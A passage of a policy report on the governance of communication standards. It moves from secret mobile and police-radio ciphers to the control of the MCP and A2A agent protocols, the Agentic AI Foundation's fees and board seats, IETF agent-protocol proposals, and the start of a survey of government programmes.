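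A congressional investigation, the Select Committee on the CCP's *Stranger Pings* (2026), has since found that three Chinese state-owned carriers kept an extensive presence in the United States after regulators denied or revoked their licences. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one carrier's network appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon servers. Chinese experts interviewed in *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence* (Chen, 2026) disputed the factual basis of the committee's claims. Traffic can cross a carrier's network without the carrier's involvement, so the routes alone don't prove that the carrier helped the hackers. They also don't show how the hackers reached the interception data.

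3GPP has begun drafting a security assurance specification for the interception systems themselves (3GPP, 2026). If operators must have these systems, the quality of that specification could matter more to their customers than the old argument over whether to standardise interception at all.

### Would different participants have changed the result?

If independent cryptographers had held half the seats in SAGE in 1998, they could have proposed a stronger GEA-1, but they could not have changed the export rules. All six SAGE members consulted their national authorities before releasing the cipher, and each authority confirmed that it was exportable in principle. A much stronger design might have failed that check and left customers in some countries with no encryption. ETSI adopted an improved cipher, GEA-2, about a year later, when the law changed, which also suggests that the export rules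 had limited GEA-1's strength.

Export law does not explain why users had to believe that GEA-1 offered 64 bits of security. ETSI could have specified a 40-bit key and said so, as the makers of exported web browsers did in the 1990s. Instead, it published the 64-bit key length, kept the design confidential and restricted the evaluation to SAGE. Independent members might have objected, but they would have had to do so before signing a confidentiality agreement.

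Six organisations shared the budget of 429 working days almost evenly. The largest share was 22.5 per cent, two organisations had 20 per cent each, and the remaining three had 12.5 per cent each. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of those shares is about 0.18, equivalent to between five and six equal participants. The problem was instead that everyone outside the group, including the people who would rely on the cipher, was shut out.

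Closed drafting seems to have done more harm than concentration did, because it hid the weakness from users and delayed its removal. The evidence is biased toward flawed ciphers, since a secret cipher becomes a case study only after somebody leaks or extracts it and finds something wrong. Still, the industry has largely changed its practice. According to GSMA's *FS.35 v3.0* (2022), designers of new mobile ciphers typically start from algorithms that have already had years of public scrutiny, and then publish the result.

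TETRA took longer to change. Murgatroyd told Zetter that governments had strongly recommended keeping even the replacement ciphers secret, and that ETSI's board had accepted this on grounds of national security, but conceded that ETSI could have decided to publish them. In November 2023, a few months after Meijer and colleagues published their findings, the TETRA committee agreed by full consensus to release all the ciphers. Critical Comms' *ETSI agrees to release TETRA algorithms to the public domain* (2023) reports that operators, users, manufacturers and governments attended the meeting.

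## Company-built agent protocols and the foundations that host them

Anyone can read MCP and A2A in full, unlike the secret ciphers that protected GPRS and police radio, but it is harder to work out who can change them. Developers were building on both protocols before any outside organisation had a formal say in their design.

### From company project to foundation

Anthropic built MCP to solve a problem its own teams were having and released it in November 2024, according to a company statement in mcp.directory's *MCP Foundation 2026*. Before then, each pairing of an AI application with a tool needed its own connector, which Xiong and colleagues call the N × M problem. Ten applications and 100 tools would need 1,000 connectors. If they all use one protocol, each implements it once, for a total of 110 implementations.

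The Model Context Protocol (2025) blog reported that by December 2025, MCP's development kits had more than 97 million downloads a month and there were 10,000 active servers, the programs that offer tools to agents through MCP. IntuitionLabs' *Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), a consultancy's guide since updated, puts downloads in 2026 at more than 110 million a month. Downloads greatly overstate the number of users, because automated systems fetch the same code every time they rebuild a product. Better evidence of wide use is that the competing products ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all support MCP.

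That December, Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. AAIF is a fund within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects.

Google handed over A2A much sooner. It announced the protocol in April 2025 with more than 50 partners and transferred it to the Linux Foundation in June, Techzine reported. IBM merged a rival protocol into A2A that August, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. On 17 August 2026, A2A moved from the Linux Foundation's general portfolio to AAIF, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

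More than 150 organisations back A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Backing a protocol can require very little of a company, so products are better evidence. Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, the assistant in its HarmonyOS operating system, and the agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to phone makers' assistants in the same way, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft support A2A on their cloud platforms. Developers' interest may have peaked, though. In November 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent2Agent (A2A)* page showed that GitHub stars, which developers use to bookmark projects, had fallen 70 per cent from the previous year (presumably this counts new stars only).

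### Legal ownership

A unit of LF Projects, a Linux Foundation company, legally hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP), according to the protocol's governance rules as of 3 December 2026. LF Projects sets trademark policy and must approve any change to the governance rules. Contributors keep the copyright in new contributions and normally license them under the Apache License 2.0, so anyone can copy the specification, alter it and publish a rival version.

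The Apache licence also gives users a free licence to any of a contributor's patents that its contribution requires. Motorola could largely decide who entered the GSM market because it had made no such promise. The Apache patent licence does not bind companies that have contributed nothing, and it may not cover a product written from scratch to follow the specification. Still, a company would find it much harder to charge later for a patented idea it contributed to MCP than for one it contributed to a mobile standard.

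When MCP moved to AAIF, the project announced that "for MCP little changes" and that the same maintainers would continue to make the decisions. Anthropic also said that the governance model would remain unchanged. The claim on mcp.directory that the move changed who defines the next version of MCP is therefore wrong, or at least premature.

### Budget, fees and board seats

The governing board of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) decides on investments, the budget, the recruitment of members and the admission of new projects. It has no say over the technical direction of the projects the foundation hosts. The table gives the fees AAIF charges companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation; other companies pay up to $20,000 more.

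| Tier | Fee | Formal say in the foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (eight places, all taken) | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the governing board |
| Gold | $200,000 | Can nominate candidates for a shared, elected board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | Can nominate people to committees |
| Associate | Free, for approved non-profits, universities and government bodies | No vote and no board seat |

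DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation* lists eight Platinum members: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each fills its own seat on the board, so together they control it. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) reports that a Shopify executive joined the board in January 2026 to represent the Gold members. Nalley, who works for AWS, became the board's chair the following month.

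Board seats are not closely proportional to the dues members pay. At list prices, the eight Platinum members pay $2.8 million in total. The 18 companies that joined as Gold members in February 2026 would pay $3.6 million in total, but they share their board representation with every other Gold member.

The foundation has grown quickly, but almost entirely in the lower tiers. It had fewer than 40 members at its launch in December 2025 and 146 on 24 February 2026, when the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 97 new ones. The new members included Huawei and Lenovo at Gold level, and the French AI company Mistral and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, at Silver. Membership reached 190 on 18 May, and only four of the 43 new members were Gold, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026). By August it was above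 250. Platinum companies' share of the membership had therefore fallen from more than a fifth to about 3 per cent, but they still had the same eight seats on the board.

The day after the launch, Melvin Carvalho called AAIF a "pay for access model" in a thread that Cornejo (2025) had started on a mailing list of the web standards body W3C. That is a fair description of both the board and the Technical Committee, which has one representative from each Platinum member. The Linux Foundation's general governance guide describes a different arrangement, in which individuals join technical committees by making technical contributions and non-members can always earn a place.

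The Technical Committee of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) decides which projects the foundation admits, and does not write protocols. Under AAIF's rules for proposals, a new project needs votes from more than half of the committee's eight members, so at least five, and then the board's approval. The applicant does not have to be a member of AAIF, and paying for membership does not guarantee much involvement. Pineda (2026) acknowledges in *A Stronger Voice* that many members wanted to contribute but found the route "foggy".

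MCP also has funding from outside AAIF's budget. Anthropic promised to keep investing in the protocol's development and maintaining its core infrastructure. If Anthropic's staff do much of the daily work, the company will have influence that does not appear in the foundation's accounts.

### Who can change MCP

MCP has had a formal procedure for changes since July 2025, when the Model Context Protocol (2025) blog introduced "Specification Enhancement Proposals". A proposal goes through these steps:

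1. Anyone can post a proposal on GitHub.
2. Maintainers review it and decide whether to sponsor it. The leader of a working group can close a proposal that does not fit the group's roadmap, but has to give reasons, and the author can appeal.
3. The core maintainers, who meet every two weeks, discuss the proposal and vote.
4. Either of the two lead maintainers can veto the result.
5. Someone with write access merges the text. Maintainers have this access for their own part of the project, and core maintainers have it for everything.

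In the Model Context Protocol project, lead maintainers appoint and remove core maintainers, and there are no term limits. Maintainers hold their positions as individuals and keep them if they change jobs. The project's governance proposal cited preventing "capture by any single organization" as one reason for this.

The project lists its eight lead and core maintainers without naming their employers. Announcements by the project and AAIF identify the employers of five of them.

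| Maintainer | Role | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| David Soria Parra | Lead | Anthropic |
| Den Delimarsky | Lead | Anthropic |
| Paul Carleton | Core | Anthropic |
| Clare Liguori | Core | AWS |
| Nick Cooper | Core | OpenAI |
| Peter Alexander, Caitie McCaffrey, Kurtis Van Gent | Core | Not given |

The names date from 3 December 2026 and the employers from announcements in February and April, so some maintainers may have changed employers since. Anthropic has at least three of the eight places, or 37.5 per cent. If the three maintainers whose employers are unidentified each work for a different company not already represented, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is 0.22, about what four or five companies with equal shares would produce. If all three work for Anthropic, the company has 75 per cent of the places and the index is 0.59.

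Even the higher figure understates Anthropic's position, because the eight people do not have equal power. The two who hold a veto both work for Anthropic. Only they can propose an amendment to the governance rules, which then needs the support of two-thirds of the core maintainers. Even if the other six all wanted to abolish the veto, they would have to persuade one of those two to propose it.

The rule that places belong to individuals does little to prevent this, because it doesn't limit how many maintainers one company may employ. 3GPP, by contrast, prefers a group's chair and vice-chairs to come from different corporate groups, and normally replaces chairs after two terms. The rule also lets a company gain influence by hiring maintainers. Delimarsky worked at Microsoft before joining Anthropic, and the rules don't require a maintainer to give up their place after such a move.

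One of MCP's two original lead maintainers, Justin Spahr-Summers, has stepped down. In April 2026, four months after the move to AAIF, the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog announced that Delimarsky would become a lead maintainer and that Liguori would join the core group. Delimarsky's appointment gave the second veto to a colleague of the other lead maintainer, although the project could have chosen someone from another company.

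There are good arguments for the arrangement. A protocol that adopts every large company's favourite feature soon becomes hard to implement, and a lead maintainer with a veto can keep it coherent. The programming language Python grew for many years under a similar system. Lead maintainers have to explain their reasoning in public, and maintainers may well put the protocol's interests before their employer's.

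In practice, Anthropic also can't impose a change by itself. If OpenAI, Google and Microsoft declined to support a new version in their products, few people would use it. This gives them an informal veto of their own, which small companies and the public don't have. The right to publish a rival version of MCP is less useful for the same reason, since developers would build few tools for a version that none of the big AI applications supported.

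### Who can change A2A

The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance*, as it stood in March 2026, openly gives the eight seats on its steering committee to companies: Google, Microsoft, Cisco, AWS, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM Research. Each company appoints one employee and can replace that person at any time. The committee appoints and removes the maintainers, who merge changes.

Every seat has one vote, so the HHI is 0.125, the lowest possible for eight seats. Most decisions need a majority of those present, and half the members make a quorum, so three companies could pass a change at a meeting that only four attended. Passing it by electronic vote would take five. Google can lose either kind of vote, while Anthropic's maintainers can lose one at MCP only if they choose to accept the result.

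All eight seats on A2A's committee belong to large technology companies. AAIF's page for A2A lists contributors from 262 organisations (1,289 contributors in total), and at least 254 of those organisations have no vote on the committee. The rules describe the eight seats as a "startup phase" and require the eight companies to choose the committee's permanent composition, by election or some other method. The new composition is due to take effect 18 months after the project began, which is December 2026 if counted from June 2025.

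AAIF now hosts both A2A and MCP, but their decision rules differ, despite its claim that its protocols are all "governed in the same way and in the same place". A2A's committee decides by majority, while MCP's lead maintainers can overrule a majority. AWS designed neither protocol, but it has a Platinum seat at AAIF, chairs its board, has a vote on A2A's committee and employs one of MCP's core maintainers.

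### What happens to outsiders' proposals

AAIF argues that A2A's backers, who include direct competitors, would stay together only if no single participant controlled the governance. Xiong and seven colleagues take a similar view. Seven of the eight work at Microsoft. They think AAIF matters less for how many members it has than for bringing protocols early into a neutral setting with lasting procedures for versioning and change control.

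A less generous interpretation is that AAIF ratifies designs that a few companies have already fixed. Its chief technology officer came close to conceding this in *Catch Them Early* (Surtani, 2026), which explains that AAIF used to admit only projects already in wide use, and that a foundation with such a rule "only ever admits work that has already won". In September 2026 AAIF announced a "Sandbox" stage for newer projects. To advance, a project needs two unaffiliated organisations using it in production and at least two contributing code over six months. The test sets no minimum share for the second contributor, so a project could pass with one company writing 99 per cent of the code.

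Outsiders have had some success in changing MCP's design, which suggests that it was not fixed in advance. MCP Apps, the protocol's first official extension, became available on 26 January 2026. It lets a tool put forms, charts and other interactive displays into a conversation, whereas previously the tool could give the application only data. Anthropic and OpenAI developed the final version together, building on software from OpenAI and on MCP-UI, a community project. ChatGPT and Claude both support it.

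Nalley credits AAIF's neutral structure with making this possible. That is doubtful, because the extension appeared only seven weeks after AAIF's launch and work on it probably started earlier. It is also unclear how far MCP-UI would have got without OpenAI, whose chatbot Anthropic could hardly ignore. MCP Apps is an optional addition, so Anthropic could accept it without giving up any part of its original design.

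The revision of 28 July 2026 changed the core of MCP by removing sessions, in which a server kept a record of its previous exchanges with an application. Sessions caused trouble for companies that spread their traffic over many machines, because the next request might reach a machine without that record. Now any machine can answer any request. The Agentic AI Foundation calls the revision the largest change since MCP's launch.

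This is strong evidence that Anthropic's first design was not permanent. The main beneficiaries were companies running MCP on a large scale, such as Google Cloud, which offers MCP servers for several of its databases. Developers had to rewrite servers that depended on sessions. The maintainers were willing to break compatibility to fix a problem for large operators, but this does not show that they would do the same for a problem that mainly affected the public.

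IBM gave up a complete protocol of its own and now has one of the eight votes on A2A. This reduced fragmentation and gave a competitor of Google's a lasting say in A2A. A small company with an equally good design would have had less to bargain with.

Neutral hosting has therefore reduced Google's control over A2A much more than Anthropic's control over MCP. In both cases, most of the companies that gained influence were also large. The ratification argument is right about who decides, but the designs are less fixed than it implies.

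Refused proposals would be a better test than accepted ones, but AAIF has little reason to publicise them. MCP's working-group leaders have to record why they close a proposal, so researchers could compare the success rates of proposals from Anthropic's staff and from others. Insiders do not always get the changes they want. Jerome Swannack, one of MCP's original architects, has argued for letting applications offer tools back to servers, but as of mid-2026 the protocol did not allow it.

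Some outsiders build on MCP without asking its maintainers to change it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Notation for the Human-Agent Symphony* describes one such proposal, the Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP), which Arsalan Shahid and colleagues presented in Amsterdam in September 2026. CHAP keeps a shared record of who gave an agent a task and what the agent did, and an optional part records when a person approved, rejected or overrode the result. CHAP runs as an ordinary MCP server, so its designers did not need permission to release it. Because it is not part of MCP itself, an application can fully support MCP without keeping such a record.

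## Agent protocols in internet and telecommunications bodies

No MCP maintainer with a known employer works for a network equipment maker or a mobile operator, and Cisco is the only such company on A2A's steering committee. Many equipment makers and operators have instead taken their ideas about agents to the IETF, where they need no paid seat and no AI company has a veto. Their most ambitious proposal there, agentproto, would create a shared protocol for conversations between agents.

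### From Montreal to Vienna

In July 2025, participants in the IETF's *Dispatch Session* (2025), which decides where new ideas should be worked on, sent a proposal for agent addresses to informal side meetings. Jonathan Rosenberg, of the call-centre software company Five9, co-organised a side meeting on agent protocols when the IETF met in Montreal that November. According to the IETF, the organisers offered a "strawman" charter, a first draft meant to attract criticism.

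By January 2026 the draft charter had three parts, which Dave Raggett summarised for a W3C mailing list. The group would describe a general framework, write a protocol for sessions between agents, and write another for collaboration, probably starting from A2A. The collaboration protocol could have made the IETF a rival to A2A's maintainers. By July the proponents had dropped that protocol and were treating MCP and A2A as applications that would run on top of the IETF's work.

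The Shenzhen meeting in March 2026 drew 801 people on site and 734 online, according to the IETF (2026). One session, called catalist, was for coordination only. Its aims included summarising the work on agents at W3C, 3GPP and the Linux Foundation and identifying what the IETF could take on, according to the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* (2026).

The IETF then held three preliminary sessions on agents in Vienna in July. It uses these "birds of a feather" sessions to find out whether a topic is ready for new work. One covered discovery, another covered collaboration among many agents, and the third, agentproto, was held on 23 July.

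### The proposed session protocol

The IETF slides *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026) use a business trip to explain the problem. A traveller's agent has passed the flight booking to one company's agent and the hotel booking to another's when the traveller says, "cancel the hotel, keep the flight." The instruction has to reach the hotel agent and interrupt its work without affecting the flight booking. The traveller may also be giving it by voice while the agents are still exchanging files.

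The proponents argued that existing protocols cannot handle this well. HTTP, the basic protocol of the web, treats each request separately. WebSocket keeps a connection open but cannot close one part of it while the rest continues. Media over QUIC, a newer way to carry live audio and video, could deliver the data but has no way to represent an agent. The proposed protocol would run between these transports and MCP or A2A, and keep track of which messages, files and tasks belong together.

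Several participants doubted that anyone needed the proposed protocol. Maxwell Gerber of Twilio pointed out that MCP's maintainers were about to remove sessions from its design, which they did five days later. Rosenberg thought MCP's difficulties with sessions showed why a new protocol was needed. Another participant replied that MCP's change made no difference because the proposed sessions would exist at a different level. But MCP has its own working group for session mechanics, so the IETF would be drafting rules on a subject that MCP's maintainers already consider theirs.

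Santosh Pallagatti of Zscaler asked why the developers of MCP and A2A, which already manage context at scale, would rebuild their protocols on top of an IETF protocol. Parisa Foroughi of Nokia noted that A2A has an identifier that agents can share when they work towards the same goal. Brian Trammell of Google suggested that the IETF could define exactly what such an identifier means, so that A2A and other protocols could adopt the definition. Writing this definition would be much less work than designing a new session protocol, and A2A's maintainers would have less reason to resist it.

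Ted Hardie proposed describing the work as passing context between several parties across trust boundaries, partly so that developers of MCP and A2A would not think it was meant to replace those protocols. Stephen Farrell of Trinity College Dublin preferred to wait until others had shown that agents could pass authorisation information safely, and then decide which gaps to fill. Farrell's approach would keep the IETF from standardising something that doesn't work, but it would leave the first and probably most influential design to companies and their foundations.

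### What the room supported

The chairs asked for shows of hands on eight questions. The table gives the results from the IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026).

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
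| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a working group form, with a charter based on the draft? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

More people were sure that the work belonged at the IETF than were sure that the problem was understood. None of these results is binding, because the IETF confirms consensus on its mailing lists.

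Although 124 people had rejected the proposed scope, 154 wanted a working group. The question on forming a group asked about a charter "based on" the draft, so people could say yes and expect changes. If everyone who answered the question on scope was also among the 210 who answered the one on forming a group, at least 68 people must have wanted a group but not the proposed scope.

The vote on scope did not record what people wanted instead. Trammell and Farrell wanted a narrower scope, and Farrell suggested dropping the framework. Pamela Dingle of Microsoft asked the group to consider adding revocation, because a session is easy to start but hard to withdraw, especially if the agent is no longer available. Altanai Bisht of Cisco Meraki objected to excluding agents' behavioural security. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the presenters, warned that some people might have answered "no" because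 the scope was incomplete rather than wrong.

The proponents got their weakest result on implementation. Only 110 people answered, compared with about 200 on most other questions, and more than three times as many offered to write or review drafts as to implement the resulting protocol. Real interest may be higher, because the chairs added this question during the session and many standards engineers cannot commit their employers' product teams. A few large implementers could also be enough. If the 42 who offered to implement it included people who could commit Huawei, Cisco and China Mobile, the protocol could reach a lot of equipment, but it would still need support from ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to reach most people who use agents.

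Charles Eckel, the area director responsible for the proposal, promised a new mailing list and encouraged people to keep revising the charter. It is unclear whether the IETF had chartered agentproto by the end of its San Francisco meeting on 20 November 2026. In early July, before the Vienna session, the IETF's page for the proposal listed it as "not chartered yet". The new discovery group's charter, dated 22 October, gives agentproto as an example of another working group to coordinate with, but its drafters may have expected agentproto to become one.

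### Who presented and who attended

Agentproto had eight presenters: three from Huawei, two from Cisco, and one each from Nokia, China Mobile and Alibaba. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of their employers is therefore:

(3² + 2² + 1² + 1² + 1²) / 8² = 16/64 = 0.25

Four companies with equal shares would produce the same result. Five of the eight presenters worked for companies based in China, and none worked for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

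The IETF's attendance list for the session includes 368 people, 40 of whom listed no employer. The figures for Huawei include five people from its US affiliate, Futurewei.

| Company | Presenters | Attendees |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 3 | 36 |
| Cisco | 2 | 18 |
| China Mobile | 1 | 16 |
| Nokia | 1 | 9 |
| Ericsson | 0 | 9 |
| Google | 0 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 1 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 1 |

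Huawei had 38 per cent of the presenters but 10 per cent of the attendees. The HHI for all attendees is about 0.02, counting each person without a listed employer as a separate employer. Google's figure is probably too low, because at least two people with no listed employer, Ian Swett and David Schinazi, gave Google as their employer in earlier IETF standards.

The presenters' figures do not establish that Huawei, or China, controlled the session. At least 71 attendees, or 19 per cent, worked for companies based in China or their foreign subsidiaries. Even if all 71 and all 40 people who listed no employer had wanted a working group, at least 43 of the 154 hands in favour would have belonged to other people. Only 38 people supported the scope, so at least 33 of the 71 did not raise their hands for a text that colleagues or compatriots had presented. Aijun Wang of state-owned China Telecom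 asked the presenters what gap they were trying to fill.

The sample of presenters is also so small that if one of Huawei's three worked for a company not otherwise represented, the HHI would fall from 0.25 to 0.19. Orie Steele, one of the chairs, compiled the draft minutes with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and marked all affiliations as provisional, but the slides give the same employers, so a mistake is unlikely. Two of Huawei's presenters work for its Canadian subsidiary, which makes their presence even weaker evidence of Chinese state direction.

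Companies can have influence at the IETF through area directors as well as presenters. Area directors appoint chairs and sit on the steering group that approves charters. Cisco employs two of them, Eckel and Éric Vyncke, and Vyncke is responsible for the discovery group. Area directors are supposed to serve the IETF as a whole, but a company worried about Huawei's three presenters should probably consider Cisco's area directors too.

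The AI companies also took some part. One of Anthropic's two attendees was Paul Carleton, a core maintainer of MCP. Dapeng Liu of Alibaba told the session that "David (from MCP)", presumably the lead maintainer David Soria Parra, had proposed a change to the draft charter. Anthropic could therefore have had some influence over the text without presenting anything.

### Who writes the drafts

In July the IETF listed 12 drafts related to agentproto. Six of them would use Media over QUIC, and four of those six have a Cisco engineer's surname, Jennings or Nandakumar, in their file names, which by convention identify an author. This suggests that Cisco had a larger part in the technical proposals than in the presentations, though the numbers are again small. Two of the four drafts have the same title, so the list may count one idea twice. The list also includes both an early version of *Framework,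 Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols* (Rosenberg and Jennings, 2026) and its replacement.

Three early drafts on discovery list their authors' employers. Farrel, Yao and colleagues (2026), who wrote *Terminology for the Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named Entities*, work for Old Dog Consulting, China Mobile, Deutsche Telekom and Infoblox. Akhavain, Moussa and King (2026) wrote the *Problem Statement*; Akhavain and Moussa work for Huawei Canada and King for Old Dog Consulting. King and Farrel (2026), both of Old Dog Consulting, wrote the *Requirements*.

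Old Dog Consulting has four of the nine author credits, Huawei two, and the other three companies one each. The HHI is 23/81, or 0.28. Counting each person once gives Old Dog Consulting and Huawei two of the seven authors each and lowers the HHI to 0.22. Old Dog is a consultancy, so clients may be paying for some of its work, but the drafts' author lists do not identify them.

### Discovery and collaboration

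The discovery proposal, DAWN, has gone further than agentproto. It aims to let software find another company's agents and learn how to contact them. In the restaurant example, the visitor's agent could look up the restaurant's name to find its booking agent's address and protocol. The group will consider building this on the Domain Name System (DNS), which already turns website names into network addresses.

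APNIC's *AI, IPv6, and the future Internet at IETF 126* (2026) reported that the Vienna session ended with enough support to continue, and predicted a formal proposal at the November meeting. The steering group moved faster, and IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) shows an approved charter and an active working group by 22 October.

On 31 August, Roman Danyliw, a member of the steering group, blocked a draft charter that limited discovery to requests "within a local network, within an organization, or between organizations", and asked what this wording excluded. Those three cases cover nearly everything. The approved charter gives narrower examples, such as finding all the agents in a shop, and limits discovery between organisations to parties that already have a trust relationship. It also excludes searching the wider internet, ranking agents and managing their identities. The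 text became much more specific after Danyliw's objection, which would not appear in any count of presenters or authors.

The exclusions leave the ranking of services, a commercially valuable decision, to others. DAWN might help an agent find the booking services of two restaurants, but whoever ranks them will influence which one gets the customer. An AI company or phone maker could rank them inside its own product, much as a search engine ranks websites.

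An earlier draft of the charter, which the IETF published for comment, proposed Adrian Farrel of Old Dog Consulting and Wes Hardaker of Google as chairs and set December 2027 as the target for submitting the protocol for approval. A2A agents can already describe themselves in a published "Agent Card". If A2A remains popular, DAWN may mainly be used to find those cards, which would still be useful.

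The third Vienna proposal, DMSC, concerns secure collaboration among changing groups of agents. According to RIPE Labs (2026), its proponents want to combine mechanisms that others have defined and consider a formal model for an "agent gateway". A gateway is a point through which agents' traffic passes, and network operators already run many gateways for other traffic. Unlike the other two sessions, the DMSC session did not ask the IETF to form a working group.

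### Agents on the web

W3C has an AI Agent Protocol Community Group. W3C's *public-agentprotocol@w3.org from November 2025 by subject* (2025) shows meetings in October and November 2025 and a request for one more supporter for a second group. Almost anyone can start a W3C community group with a few supporters, and its reports are not W3C standards, so these groups are weak evidence of what W3C will eventually approve.

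The draft charter of the second group, the Semantic Agent Communication Community Group, covers the meaning of messages more than their delivery. Its scope includes identity, delegation and records of what agents intended and did. Two agents might exchange a message without error but interpret it differently, for example on whether "book a table" includes permission to pay a deposit. A shared vocabulary could prevent that if developers of MCP and A2A adopt it.

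*W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) found less direct duplication between the two organisations than one might expect. The IETF has one group on authenticating automated visitors to websites and another on letting publishers express preferences about how AI systems use their content. The second group deliberately does not enforce those preferences or check whether anyone respects them. Groups with such narrow tasks are easier to keep from duplicating each other's work than groups that each want to define a framework for agents.

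Agentproto is more likely to cause duplication. Its proposed framework would describe how identity, authorisation, discovery and transport fit together, though other groups are responsible for each of those subjects. To address this, the charter let agentproto identify a gap and ask the relevant group to fill it, but not require it to. Arnaud Taddei opposed the framework and suggested drawing on existing work at the ITU. Eliot Lear of Cisco warned that frameworks are risky, citing one that arguably nobody had deployed, but thought the effort would be worthwhile if it produced one or two useful parts.

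### Agents in mobile networks

3GPP is studying AI agents as part of its work on 6G. For example, an operator might give an agent on a customer's phone an identity tied to the SIM card, or let it ask the network for a faster connection during a video call. The operator could also use its own agents to run the network. These uses need different rules, because a customer's agent should have very limited power over the network, while an operator's agent may be able to switch off a mast.

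Huawei has taken A2A-T, a version of A2A for telecommunications networks, to TM Forum, an association of operators and their suppliers. Suppose a mast fails, and an operator's fault-handling agent has to ask an equipment supplier's agent for a diagnosis. Standard A2A can carry the request, but the two companies must also agree on terms for the fault, the equipment and the permitted repairs. A telecommunications version can add these terms without requiring every A2A developer to learn them.

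A2A-T is evidence that Chinese telecommunications standards and American AI standards overlap, because Huawei built it on a protocol that Google introduced, as it did for the assistant on its phones. In 2019, Huawei took New IP, its redesign of the Internet Protocol, to the ITU. By contrast, it brought its agentproto proposal to the IETF with companies from several countries, and the proposal would reuse the IETF's transport protocols.

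### Why companies choose different bodies

Telecommunications companies have practical reasons to work at the IETF and 3GPP. They already employ engineers who know the procedures, and having them cover agents too costs much less than building a new standards team. Companies such as Huawei and Cisco could also sell equipment that provides discovery, identity, session management and monitoring, which the agentproto slides present as needs of operators and implementers.

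AI companies have less to gain from moving their protocols to the IETF. MCP changed its core design in July 2026 and developers could use the new version at once, whereas in 2020 the median IETF standard took more than three years to go from first draft to publication. An IETF working group would also require control over changes to any specification it adopted. Anthropic's two lead maintainers would give up their veto over MCP, and Google, which has a seat on A2A's committee, would instead have to argue its case on a mailing list with everyone else. This makes the IETF attractive to companies that don't hold such positions.

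Patents may matter too. IETF participants must disclose relevant patents they know their employer owns, or stay out of the discussion, but they don't have to license them for free. MCP's contributors normally have to license theirs for free, whereas 3GPP's can charge royalties, so a company with a valuable patent on agent communication would earn more if 3GPP adopted the idea than if MCP did. The Vienna minutes contain no evidence that royalties motivated agentproto, but companies rarely disclose such motives.

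The division is far from complete. Cisco has a vote on A2A's steering committee, and its employees include presenters and area directors at the IETF. Google introduced A2A, and a Google employee was a proposed chair of DAWN. Alibaba develops some of the leading Chinese AI models, deploys MCP and presented at agentproto. Large companies can afford to take part in several bodies and put most effort into whichever gives them the best result, while small companies usually have to guess which body will matter.

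### If the protocols diverge

The IETF could produce a session protocol that MCP and A2A adopt as a lower layer, or one that hardly anyone uses. A little-used protocol would waste some effort but do little harm to the people who use agents. It would be worse if mobile networks and phones required one way of managing sessions while AI applications and most online tools used another.

Companies would then need gateways to translate between protocols. Suppose a phone's agent uses the IETF protocol to send "cancel the hotel, keep the flight", but the hotel's agent only supports a protocol with no way to cancel part of a task. The gateway could cancel everything, cancel nothing or return an error. It could also drop a request for the traveller's confirmation, or answer it on the traveller's behalf. The gateway's operator would decide how to handle these cases, and so would gain power over both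 sides without having written either protocol.

A complete split seems unlikely, because too many companies have products on both sides. Huawei and Tencent use A2A to connect assistants with other companies' apps, and would have to maintain two systems if Chinese networks required something incompatible. The agentproto proponents also said they wanted to support MCP and A2A rather than replace them.

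Partial differences are harder to avoid. MCP's maintainers removed sessions only days after engineers in Vienna asked the IETF to standardise them, and both groups had good reasons. Some people belong to both communities, which helps, but neither community can direct the other. If the IETF charters agentproto, the first useful sign will be whether any of MCP's or A2A's maintainers implement one of its drafts.

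## Government programmes for agent standards

A government could impose a design on both MCP's maintainers and the IETF's engineers, at least within its own territory, whereas neither group can impose one on the other. China, the United States and the European Union all have programmes that affect agents. China's industry ministry commissioned a national series of standards. The American standards agency, NIST, consults companies and encourages them to write the protocols. The EU sets broad legal duties and gives legal effect to standards that specify the details.

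| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | Commissioning | Convening | Legal effect |
| Who writes the standards | A state institute with companies and universities | Companies and existing standards bodies; NIST adds guidance | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request |
| Do they cover messages between agents? | Yes | Yes, in protocols that industry writes | No |
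| Do companies have to follow them? | Not yet | No, though buyers may ask for it | No, but following them makes it easier to show compliance with the law |

### China's agent-interconnection series

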